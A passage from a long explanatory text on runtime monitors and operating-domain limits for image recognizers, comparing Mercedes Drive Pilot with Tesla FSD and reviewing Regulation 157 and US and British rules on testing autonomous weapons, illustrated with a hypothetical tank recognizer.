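Researchers often score a monitor by its safety gain (wrong answers rejected), residual hazard (wrong answers accepted) and availability cost (right answers rejected), each as a share of all images. Here they are about 16.5%, 5% and 17.5%. A safety gain means little by itself, because rejecting 340 images at random would also remove about 73 errors, a gain of 7.3%, but leave the error rate among the accepted images at 21.5%.

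The benefit also depends on how often the recognizer leaves its domain. If only 10 of the 1,000 images come from outside the domain, the same monitor rejects 99 images from inside it and 9 from outside, and the error rate falls only from about 5.6% to 5.1%. Eleven of every twelve alarms are then false, so an operator will probably start to ignore them. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) proposes using failure rates from earlier tests to make live warnings more accurate.

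### Brightness, contrast and edges

The simplest monitors calculate a few numbers from each picture. DLR's check, which exposed the taped lens, measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applies the same four measures to a program that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The monitor fits a curve to each measure's values in the training pictures and rejects any new picture with a value far into the tails.

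A second monitor in the same test runs whenever the runway detector reports a runway. It checks whether the numbers in one of the detector network's last layers lie within ranges typical of correct detections in training.

The test used 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data, then the same pictures with simulated fog, blur and noise. An answer counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. The percentages below follow from the published scores.

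| Pictures | Detector wrong | Simple checks: errors missed | Simple checks: right answers rejected | Internal check: errors missed | Internal check: right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 80% | 19% | 80% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 63% | 41% | 79% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 4% | 94% | 73% | 13% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 85% | 22% | 84% | 18% |
| Heavy frosted-glass blur | 41% | 30% | 73% | 80% | 18% |
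| Heavy noise | 82% | 0% | 100% | 94% | 46% |

On clean pictures, the simple checks rejected 20% of the wrong answers and 19% of the right ones, so they were hardly better than chance. Both monitors combined with a third, which checked the aircraft's position and angle, rejected 41% of the clean pictures but lowered the error rate only from 20% to 18%.

The simple checks are much better at detecting severe damage to the picture. They rejected almost every picture in heavy fog, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. Those rejections are correct if the written domain excludes fog, whatever the detector's accuracy, but they make the system almost useless in heavy fog if the domain includes it.

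The most worrying result for dirty lenses is that medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the detector's errors, yet the simple checks rejected about as many pictures as they did with a clean lens. DLR's three layers of tape removed most of the edges from the picture, but a thinner film of dirt might not.

The internal check missed about two-thirds of the errors or more at every setting. One likely reason is that it examines only reported runways, so it cannot catch a missed one. A similar monitor on the tank recognizer might remove some false alarms but would help little with missed tanks.

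### Distance from the training images

An image network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, its features, before it gives an answer. Pictures with similar content and appearance usually have similar features, so a monitor can measure how far a new picture is from the training pictures. One common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (f · g) / (|f| × |g|)

where f and g are two lists of features, f · g is the sum of their products, number by number, and |f| is the length of f. In an invented example with only two features, the average training picture has the features (3, 4). A picture with (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and one with (5, 0) has 15/25, or 0.6. If the monitor's threshold is 0.9, it accepts the (4, 3) picture and rejects the other.

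Comparing a new picture with the average of the training pictures can fail when the training pictures form separate groups. If half the tank photographs show summer grass and half show autumn mud, the average falls between the two groups, where there may be no pictures. Density methods avoid this problem by estimating how crowded the training features are around the new picture. A Gaussian mixture models the training features as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and a normalizing flow learns a reversible transformation that turns them into a single bell-shaped cloud.

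Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared such monitors on street pictures. They took the features from large pretrained networks, not from the network the monitor was meant to protect. They then set each monitor to accept 95% of clear pictures and counted how many bad-weather pictures it also accepted. A monitor that rejected pictures at random would accept 95% of the bad-weather pictures too. The table shows results with normalizing flows.

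| Source of the features | Light simulated fog missed | Heavy simulated fog missed | Real rain missed | Real snow missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 36% | 0% | 35% | 4% |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 67% | 21% | 22% | 3% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 52% | 9% | 58% | 34% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 88% | 70% | 67% | 38% |

The real rain and snow pictures are from ACDC, the Swiss street collection. The Grounding DINO monitor missed 8% or fewer of ACDC's fog and night pictures. These are good results for obvious changes, but even the best monitor missed more than a fifth of the rain pictures. The snow and fog results may also overstate how well the monitors detect weather, because ACDC's camera was behind a windshield on those drives, which could have helped a monitor tell their pictures from the clear ones.

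Dirty lenses may be easier to detect than rain in the air. The Grounding DINO monitor missed no more than 2% of pictures with simulated raindrops on the lens, but it missed a third of those with real rain. Testing it only on the simulated raindrops would not have revealed the higher miss rate in real rain.

Monitors that use the protected network's own outputs did far worse. In heavy simulated fog, five of them missed between 90% and 99% of the pictures, which is close to chance. This fits the earlier evidence that a network's confidence is unreliable outside its domain.

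Rejecting unfamiliar pictures reduced errors slightly. Keser and colleagues took a network trained on pictures of German streets, ran it on pictures of Indian roads, and ranked the Indian pictures by their similarity to the German ones. Keeping only the most familiar quarter raised the network's overlap score by about six points, from 43.6 to 49.4, which is a small gain for discarding three-quarters of the pictures.

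### Monitors trained on the recognizer's errors

The recognizer can identify some unfamiliar pictures correctly and still make mistakes on familiar ones, so some researchers train the monitor to predict errors directly. They run the recognizer on labeled pictures, record which answers are wrong, and use those records to train the monitor as a second program.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built such a monitor from rules that people can read. They ran a standard object detector on street pictures and recorded whether it missed anything in each one. The monitor's inputs were the weather, the type of street, the time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness, blur and contrast. It formed ten groups of similar conditions from 6,127 pictures, each with one typical example and a rule predicting whether the detector would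 be reliable in conditions like that example.

The rules are "fuzzy" because a picture can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree:

membership = 1 / (1 + d²/s²)

where d is the distance between the picture's conditions and the typical example, and s is the spread of the group. A picture at distance s has a membership of 0.5, and one at twice that distance has 0.2.

Eight of the ten groups were reliable. The other two were a dim kind of clear night and a kind of overcast day, both on city streets. Few people would have guessed that the overcast group was unreliable, especially as a group of snowy daytime streets counted as reliable. Salvi and colleagues turned the groups into a written domain, with the two unreliable ones as exceptions. This has an advantage over a bare similarity score, because an engineer can read a rule and challenge it. However, the rules describe each exception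 by a single point, such as a brightness of 18.167, so they don't define where the exception begins or ends.

They then tested the monitor on new pictures inside that domain, alongside a random monitor and three standard classifiers trained on the same data. All figures are shares of the pictures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
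| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

Salvi and colleagues write that their fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the others while keeping the system available. Their table supports only the availability claim. The monitor rejected very few right answers because it rejected only about 3% of the pictures. It caught about 4% of the errors, which lowered the error rate from 41.4% to 41.0%. In a second test, limited to missed cars that could have led to a collision, its safety gain was zero. The neural network caught about 85% of those misses but reduced availability by 77%.

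Their explanation is that the detector was already working inside a domain chosen for reliability, so the monitor could improve little. This is reasonable for the dangerous misses, which occurred in only about 0.5% of the pictures, but hard to accept for missed objects in general, since the detector missed something in about 40% of the pictures.

The comparison is also weakened by inconsistent totals. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which is the same for every monitor, but the totals in the table range from 39.6% to 47.5%, so small differences between the monitors are meaningless. None of the standard classifiers was clearly better than random rejection, which suggests that a few weather labels and quality measures contain little information about whether a detector will miss something in a particular picture.

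An error predictor can also meet conditions missing from its own training. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) trains a monitor to forecast a detector's precision and recall on degraded pictures, so that software can adjust the detector's confidence threshold. The forecast precision-recall curves were off by 0.051 on average when training included frosted-glass blur and by 0.161 when it did not, which was worse than the 0.099 from a forecast that assumed average behavior. Leaving out noise made much less difference, raising the error from 0.062 to 0.085. These tests of omitted conditions come from a single training run. In fog, adjusting the threshold made the detector slightly worse than leaving it alone, even when the monitor had trained on fog.

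### Learning when a black box is about to fail

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, also learn a monitor from failures, but they judge the whole system instead of single pictures. Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from a wing camera how far an aircraft is from the centerline of a runway. A controller steers by its estimates. Torfah and colleagues treated the network as a black box, with no information about its training pictures, and proceeded as follows:

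1. They described the possible conditions in a small program: any time from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., six types of cloud, rain in a third of runs, and a starting position up to 8 metres from the centerline.
2. They ran 500 simulated taxiing runs under conditions drawn from that description.
3. They labeled each moment of each run by what happened next. The aircraft was supposed to get within 2.5 metres of the centerline and stay there. A moment counted as safe if the aircraft met this requirement in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps later.
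4. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label from conditions that an aircraft can measure. They made missed dangers count for more than false alarms.
5. In new runs, an alert from the tree switched control from the network to a stand-in for a human pilot.

The five-step delay in the labels makes the monitor a warning system, which is useful because it is late to call a pilot once an aircraft is 2.5 metres off the centerline.

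The first tree could use only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It gave alerts mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, because the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. Under heavy cloud, with no shadow, it gave far fewer alerts. The aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near a stretch where black skid marks covered the centerline. Torfah and colleagues then gave the tree information about skid marks over the last ten steps, and the new monitor handed over control on that stretch and returned it afterwards.

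They give example runs but no rates of missed failures or false alarms, so their work is evidence that the method can find hidden weaknesses, but not that the resulting monitor is reliable. All the runs were simulated. Even a coarse division of the conditions gives 6,144 combinations, far more than the 500 runs could cover. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a version of the approach that searches for cases where the monitor is wrong and runs more simulations in response.

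*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several networks. Its monitor uses conditions such as weather and time of day to estimate how likely each network is to break a safety rule. It then picks the safest network, or a slower but verified backup if none is safe enough. In two simulated driving tests, this worked better than methods that ignored the conditions. The tank team could use a similar monitor to choose between a daylight recognizer and a thermal one, but only after testing both.

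### Domains in human terms

Anyone writing an operating domain for TaxiNet would almost certainly have included clear afternoons. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, warn of this kind of mistake. They argue that a domain written in terms of roads, signs and weather reflects how people see the world, while a network receives arrays of numbers. Fog that is hard for a driver may be easy for the network, and the network may mistake a mural for a bus. Tests planned around such a domain can therefore give false confidence by missing conditions in which the network fails.

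Ryan and McDermid still want people to write down a domain and design the network for it. Engineers should then probe the finished network to find where it works, and monitor for the gaps. They would retrain only if a gap is dangerous and nothing else in the system can make up for it, partly because each retraining may move the gaps. They offer no experiment and say they are unsure how feasible this is.

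Hodge and colleagues, also at York, explain how gaps can occur inside a written domain, using the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training pictures, and the network may fail to learn another European sign despite training on pictures of it. A list of permitted conditions would exclude the Chinese sign but not the other two.

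*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) comes close to the probing Ryan and McDermid want. It keeps the road scenes fixed, varies weather and light together, and maps the combinations in which each detector reaches a required score. Each boundary applies to only one detector, so a team that replaced its tank recognizer would have to map a new one, even if the written domain stayed the same.

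A monitor that judges conditions from image features, rather than from a list written by people, has much the same weakness as the recognizer, because nobody can tell from its numbers why it accepted a picture or which pictures it will accept next. Torfah and colleagues argue that a monitor has to be more trustworthy than the system it guards, and therefore open to inspection. They also advise against using TaxiNet's camera images as the monitor's input. Rules about measured conditions are easier to verify and certify, since a tester can check a rule across a light meter's whole range but can't check an image monitor on every possible picture.

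Testing an image monitor takes less work than testing the recognizer, because the team doesn't need to know which pictures contain tanks. To show that the monitor misses no more than 1% of foggy pictures, the team needs about 300 independent ones, and the monitor must reject them all. The team can't run this test for a kind of haze that nobody has photographed.

The York argument is a strong reason to doubt that a written list fully describes where a recognizer works, but a much weaker reason to drop the list, since the monitors that might replace it missed at least a fifth of the real rain. It seems best to keep the written limits and use the image monitor only to reject pictures that those limits would allow. A picture taken at midnight would then still be rejected even if the monitor classified it as familiar.

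This also changes how strict the image monitor should be. Suppose the clock, light meter and other instruments remove 280 of the 300 outside images in the first example, leaving 700 inside images and 20 outside ones, mostly from a dirty lens. The error rate is then 6.5%. The original monitor would lower it to 5.2% but reject 70 inside images. A more lenient monitor that catches only 60% of the outside images and rejects 1% of the inside ones would lower it to 5.6% and reject only 7 inside images. The stricter monitor would be hard to justify unless errors were very harmful.

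A dirty lens stays dirty, so the monitor can wait until it has rejected, say, half of the last 100 pictures before alerting the operator to clean it. Waiting reduces random false alarms, but the monitor may still fail to detect some films of dirt. The team can test for this on any clear day by smearing the lens with mud, dust, oil and water, a little at a time, and recording when the recognizer starts to miss tanks and when the monitor starts to reject pictures.

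## Automated cars: a domain enforced by the car and one left to the driver

When a monitor detects fog or dusk, a person or another system has to take over. Carmakers have worked on this handover for years, and two chose very different designs. Mercedes-Benz restricted its Drive Pilot system to a narrow operational domain, and the car blocked automated driving outside it. Tesla lets drivers use its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, on most roads and in most weather, and largely leaves them to judge when the software can't handle the conditions.

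Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system and FSD, despite its name, is a Level 2 system under J3016, a standard for levels of automation from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself under stated conditions, and the driver can look away but has to take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver when it is operating within its domain.

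### The limits on Drive Pilot

In December 2021 Drive Pilot became the first Level 3 system to win approval under UN Regulation 157, the international rules for such systems. Mercedes-Benz (2021) offered it for heavy motorway traffic in Germany. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later issued a permit that explicitly limits the light and weather in which the system may be used (California DMV, 2023). The table gives the limits that the company and the department announced.

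| | Germany, 2021 | California, 2023 | Germany, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 64 km/h (40 mph) | 95 km/h |
| Roads | 13,191 km of motorway | designated highways in five regions, and Interstate 15 towards Nevada | the same 13,191 km |
| Traffic | dense | not stated | flowing |
| Light and weather | not stated | daylight; no heavy rain, heavy fog or flooded roads | "certain conditions" |

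The California permit also excluded construction zones and any other weather that would affect the system's performance. Buyers had to watch a video about the system's capabilities before Mercedes would activate it.

Several sensors helped check these limits. A positioning system and a detailed digital map located the car to within a few centimetres, and the map data included accidents and roadworks. A sensor in the wheel well measured wetness, and microphones picked up sirens. The car also had cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The steering, brakes and electrical supply had backups so the car could still hand over control safely after a failure. Mercedes didn't explain in its announcements how the car recognized dusk or how thick fog had to be to count as heavy.

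The increase in speed took two steps. The original Regulation 157 allowed no more than 60 km/h, and an amended version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the maximum to 130 km/h. Before its cars could drive faster, Mercedes also had to obtain a new German approval, which it announced in *Approved* (2024). Existing cars needed only a software update to reach 95 km/h. The amended regulation also requires a better fallback for the wider domain. Any car that drives itself faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

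The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) that Mercedes has since dropped Drive Pilot from the S-Class unveiled in January 2026 and from the revised EQS. Demand was low for an option that cost 5,000 to 9,000 euros in Germany, or $2,500 a year in the United States, and worked mainly in traffic jams on fine days. Mercedes's technology chief acknowledged that its usefulness was limited.

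The replacement is a Level 2 system that also handles city streets, with the driver watching throughout. Its listed sensors don't include lidar, which Mercedes had considered essential at Level 3. La Rocco reports in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that the system will reach Stuttgart and Munich first, at the end of 2026. Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and expects to mass-produce Level 4 cars only after 2030.

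The withdrawal is good evidence that a domain can be too narrow for customers to want the product, but it is no evidence that the lockout was unsafe or that it was safer than Tesla's approach.

### Common terms for light and weather

"Heavy rain" is as vague a limit as "fog". If one maker sets the threshold at 4 millimetres an hour and another at 8 (invented figures), their cars can have identical written domains but behave differently in the same storm.

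The standard ISO 34503, the source of the term "target operational domain", provides a common set of categories for describing a domain. It separates fixed surroundings (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and moving elements (such as traffic). The earlier British specification PAS 1883 has a similar purpose, and ASAM's OpenODD is a machine-readable format for such descriptions.

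Engineers can use a shared vocabulary to compare two domains or check one automatically, but not to determine which limits a particular system can safely meet.

### What Regulation 157 requires at the edge of the domain

The United Nations lists 57 parties to Regulation 157. Its sensing rules set no fixed limit for fog or darkness. Instead, the manufacturer describes how the car will detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and what it will do about them, and an approved test body assesses the description. The handover then works as follows:

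1. Automated driving can start only if the driver is belted in and available to take over, the system has passed its self-check, and the road and surroundings are suitable. If any of these conditions later fails, the car must normally prompt the driver at once.
2. The prompt combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Films and other entertainment on the car's screens stop. The car keeps driving and may slow down.
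3. Within 4 seconds, the car must make the prompt more urgent and, if it is moving, add a warning that the driver can feel.
4. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the first prompt unless it has a severe fault. It turns on its hazard lights, normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s², and aims for the safest place it can reach.
5. The car then stays where it is until somebody moves it manually. The driver can't reactivate the system until the next time the engine starts.

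For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must prompt the driver early enough that it can still stop before the event if nobody responds. The regulation classes bad weather as an unplanned event, so the car prompts the driver when it detects the weather. Sunset isn't among the regulation's examples, but its time is known in advance, so it would make sense to treat it as a planned event.

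The ten-second wait has an awkward consequence. If a car travels at speed v, waits t seconds and then brakes at a rate a, it covers

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 95 km/h, or 26.4 metres a second, the car travels 264 metres during the 10-second wait and another 87 metres while braking, about 350 metres in all. At 130 km/h the total is about 520 metres. A car that enters a fog bank without slowing down first may therefore have to drive through several hundred metres of fog, which is outside its domain. The manufacturer has to show that the car can manage this, so the limit for normal use needs a margin, as the tank recognizer's limits do.

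The regulation also links a car's top speed to the forward range of its sensors, which must be at least 46 metres for 60 km/h, 60 metres for 80 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. If fog shortens the range, the car has to reduce its maximum speed so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle. On these figures, a car approved for 95 km/h whose sensors reach only 60 metres in fog should drive no faster than 80 km/h.

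### Whether the driver is ready

A Level 3 driver may read but may not fall asleep or climb into the back. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it detects fewer, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it prompts the driver to take over. During a handover, the car gives up control only when the driver takes hold of the steering wheel.

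These checks are useful but measure readiness only indirectly. A driver who has been watching a film can grab the wheel within three seconds and still not know that a lorry is alongside or that traffic has stopped ahead. Ten seconds may be plenty in a slow queue on a clear day but too little in fast traffic at the edge of a fog bank. The regulation requires "sufficient time" for a safe handover and leaves the manufacturer and the test body to work out how long that is.

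Stopping is a fallback with its own risks. A car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may be hard for the next driver to see, which is a good reason for the higher-speed rule about reaching the hard shoulder.

### The investigation into Tesla's FSD

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into FSD on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. The agency wanted to know whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond properly, whether there had been similar crashes, and what Tesla's software updates had changed.

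The number of crashes had risen to nine by March 18, 2026, when the agency moved to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis. In a later document with the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA reports that FSD either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA says the new stage covers about 3.2 million cars and includes a review of six more recent incidents. TTNews noted that it could lead to a recall.

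An alert just before impact is of little use. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 90 metres to stop. Without braking, the car covers that distance in 3.2 seconds, so if the alert comes less than 3.2 seconds before the car would hit a stationary vehicle, braking alone can't prevent the collision.

Tesla introduced software to detect degraded camera performance in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. It started work on an improved version on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so nine may be an undercount.

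In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests. Several of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), amount to asking for a written and tested domain:

- the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the kinds of poor visibility that the software can't recognize
- the time between the appearance of poor visibility, the alert and the end of automated driving
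- the number of fog, glare and dust examples used to train and test the software that detects poor visibility, and how often it was right

The agency also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The investigation mostly excludes ordinary rain and darkness, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The nine crashes are therefore poor evidence about how FSD performs at night.

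Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to September 23 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written article on a Chinese finance site, still treated the investigation as current on December 5 and mentioned no recall.

### Tesla's position and the evidence against it

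Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. Its other public statements are much bolder. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." The company also posted that FSD works anywhere it is available, "not just on one highway at noon in July in perfect conditions". In April 2025 Tesla told investors that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

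Musk has also defended using only cameras. As 试驾备忘录 summarizes his view, conflicting sensor readings confuse the system, and that ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Such conflicts are a real engineering problem, but they also provide useful information. If radar detects a stopped vehicle that the cameras miss, the conflict can prompt the software to slow the car and alert the driver. With cameras alone, the software that checks for poor visibility has to rely largely on the same images that poor visibility has degraded.

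The better argument for Tesla's design is that a supervising driver can also see fog and is already watching the road, so handover should take less time than at Level 3. This is reasonable for thick fog but less so for glare, because a driver wearing sunglasses or sitting behind a visor can't tell how badly the sun is dazzling a camera. Experience can also mislead drivers. Someone whose car has handled light fog twenty times has learned little about how it will handle thicker fog, but will probably be less ready to intervene. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

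The crashes are good evidence that FSD can fail to warn drivers in time in conditions that are common on the road, which is enough to make driver judgment a weak way of enforcing a domain. They don't show how often the alerts fail, because a timely alert usually prevents the crash that would have led to a report. They also don't show that FSD is more dangerous in fog than an unaided driver, because people crash in fog too and nobody has published how many kilometres FSD has driven in it.

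### A lockout for the tank recognizer

If the tank team writes "daylight only" in the manual, it relies on every operator to remember the rule and notice dusk while busy. A warning on the screen is better, but an operator can ignore it or miss it, as with a yellow alert that has no chime. The strongest of the three measures is a lockout, which stops the recognizer from giving answers outside its domain.

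A lockout needs a safe state to fall back to, and a blank screen isn't always one. A car can stop, but someone still has to watch the field after the recognizer switches off. A tank driving straight at the camera at 36 km/h crosses the recognizer's whole range, from 1,000 metres to 200, in 80 seconds. If fog triggers the lockout and the operator takes two minutes to fetch a thermal sight and start searching, the tank can cross that range unseen.

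Dusk is easier to plan for, but the operator may need far longer than a driver to take over. Eyes take up to about half an hour to adapt fully to the dark, and those of someone who has been looking at a bright screen have not begun to adapt. It would be better for a second person, away from the screen, to start watching before the recognizer reaches its limit.

For sudden changes, the team could copy the car's escalation. The recognizer would sound an alarm, and the operator would press a button after starting to search by other means. If nobody pressed it within, for example, 20 seconds, the alarm would go to a second person and the commander's map would mark the field as unwatched. In the meantime, the screen could keep showing possible tanks, labeled "untested conditions", because they might draw the operator's eye to a real one. It would never report that the field is clear, since a false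 all-clear could stop the search. Showing possible tanks in untested conditions is acceptable only if a person checks each report before anyone acts on it. A recognizer connected to a weapon would need a stricter fallback, including stopping an attack.

Regulation 157 also forbids the car to switch automatically to a lesser form of continuous steering or speed control when the driver takes over, a switch that could leave the driver unsure who is driving. The tank system likewise shouldn't replace its daylight recognizer with a thermal one at sunset without telling the operator, who needs to know which program is running and in what conditions the team has tested it.

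Drive Pilot's commercial failure shows the risk of limits that are too tight. At a latitude of 50 degrees, the team's invented rule that the sun must be at least 10 degrees above the horizon allows nearly 14 hours of use a day in late June but under 5 in late December, and rain or fog would reduce those hours further. Soldiers who find the recognizer locked for most of the day will leave it behind or look for a way around the lock.

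The team can reduce that temptation by photographing tanks under a lower sun, testing again and, if the results are good enough, lowering the limit. If the team allows an override in the meantime, the system should record the time and reason for each use, much as Regulation 157 requires cars to record every handover prompt and its cause. The team could also use these records to find out which untested conditions soldiers most often need, and take pictures in those next.

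## Who must set and enforce limits on a weapon's use

Armed forces mostly approve their own weapons, under internal rules and the law of war, whereas carmakers in Europe need an outside authority's approval before they can sell a self-driving car. The best-known internal rules for weapons that can choose targets are in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

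In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version of the directive as the latest, and no later one appears to be public. But the wording may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would reduce them if the new version shortened testing. Congress may also add its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a committee's proposals that emphasize human judgment but also urge the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

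### What the directive requires

The directive requires enough realistic testing to give confidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts. The tests must also give confidence that the weapon completes each engagement within the time, the area and the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that the commander and operator intend. The directive doesn't mention fog, snow or darkness. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended limits has to break it off or get more input from the operator before continuing.

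This resembles the handover that Regulation 157 requires of cars. If a weapon used the tank recognizer, fog moving in would be a reason to stop or request human input, but only if someone had specified visibility as a constraint. Otherwise, the weapon could continue in fog without breaking that rule.

Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any change to it requires further testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require more tests. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended environments differ "substantially" from the approved ones. The directive doesn't define "substantially", but adapting a desert weapon for snow would probably require one.

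A commander might also take an unmodified weapon somewhere new. The directive requires combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region such as the Middle East, to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification. This is the directive's closest rule to restricting a recognizer to its tested conditions. Commanders can follow this rule only if they know what the tests covered. The directive requires training on a system's limitations, but it doesn't require a written list of tested conditions with the weapon.

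Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. The Army needed this in Ukraine, where some of Maven's retraining happened overnight. But nobody has fully tested a recognizer that was updated overnight. The directive addresses this by calling for automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. These tools can show that an update has broken something that used to work, but they are much weaker evidence that the updated recognizer works in real snow.

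The directive divides enforcement among several offices. The services test their own weapons, the Pentagon's AI office issues guidance on testing AI, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether the tests of major weapons were realistic. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The office will probably have less time to check which weather conditions a test left out. That check matters more for weapons that use machine learning than for most others because, as the Pentagon acknowledges, testers lack a theory for using such a system's test results to predict how it will perform in untested conditions.

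Britain calls for retesting in a broader range of circumstances. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires AI systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits and calls for regular review and testing of those limits, particularly when a system learns or enters a new context. A first winter would count as a new context even if the weapon and the country stayed the same. The ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, make senior officers responsible for putting such principles into practice.

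### A recognizer on a screen and a recognizer on a weapon

The American directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. The tank team's camera probably falls outside it as long as it sits on a mast and displays its results on a screen. If the same recognizer points out targets to the gunner of an armed vehicle, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the testing rules apply. If the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once switched on, it is autonomous and usually needs the senior review as well.

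Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specifically the operator chooses the target. It is semi-autonomous if the operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks for it to engage. A drone launched to find and attack any T-72 is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a class of targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces use the weapons.

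The exemption for unarmed systems is convenient for operators of surveillance cameras, but a false "tank" on a screen can lead to an artillery strike half an hour later, ordered by an officer who may not know that the camera was pointed into fog. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would need a new definition. That would probably bring the team's recognizer under the testing rules. It would also bring in much software that has little influence on who gets attacked, so the department would need a way to exclude it.

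### Weapons reviews and the duty to verify targets

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

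A lawyer who reviews a recognizer needs its error rates. If the team has tested it only in clear daylight, the lawyer can assess that use but has no factual basis for approving automatic attacks at night. The lawyer should approve the weapon for its written domain, meaning the weather and light in which it was tested, and make that domain a condition of the approval. A commander who later wants to use it at night then has to go back to the lawyers as well as the testers.

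A weapon that has passed the review can still be used in an unlawful attack. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Under the protocol, the people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't.

How much an alarm from the recognizer contributes to verification depends on two of its rates:

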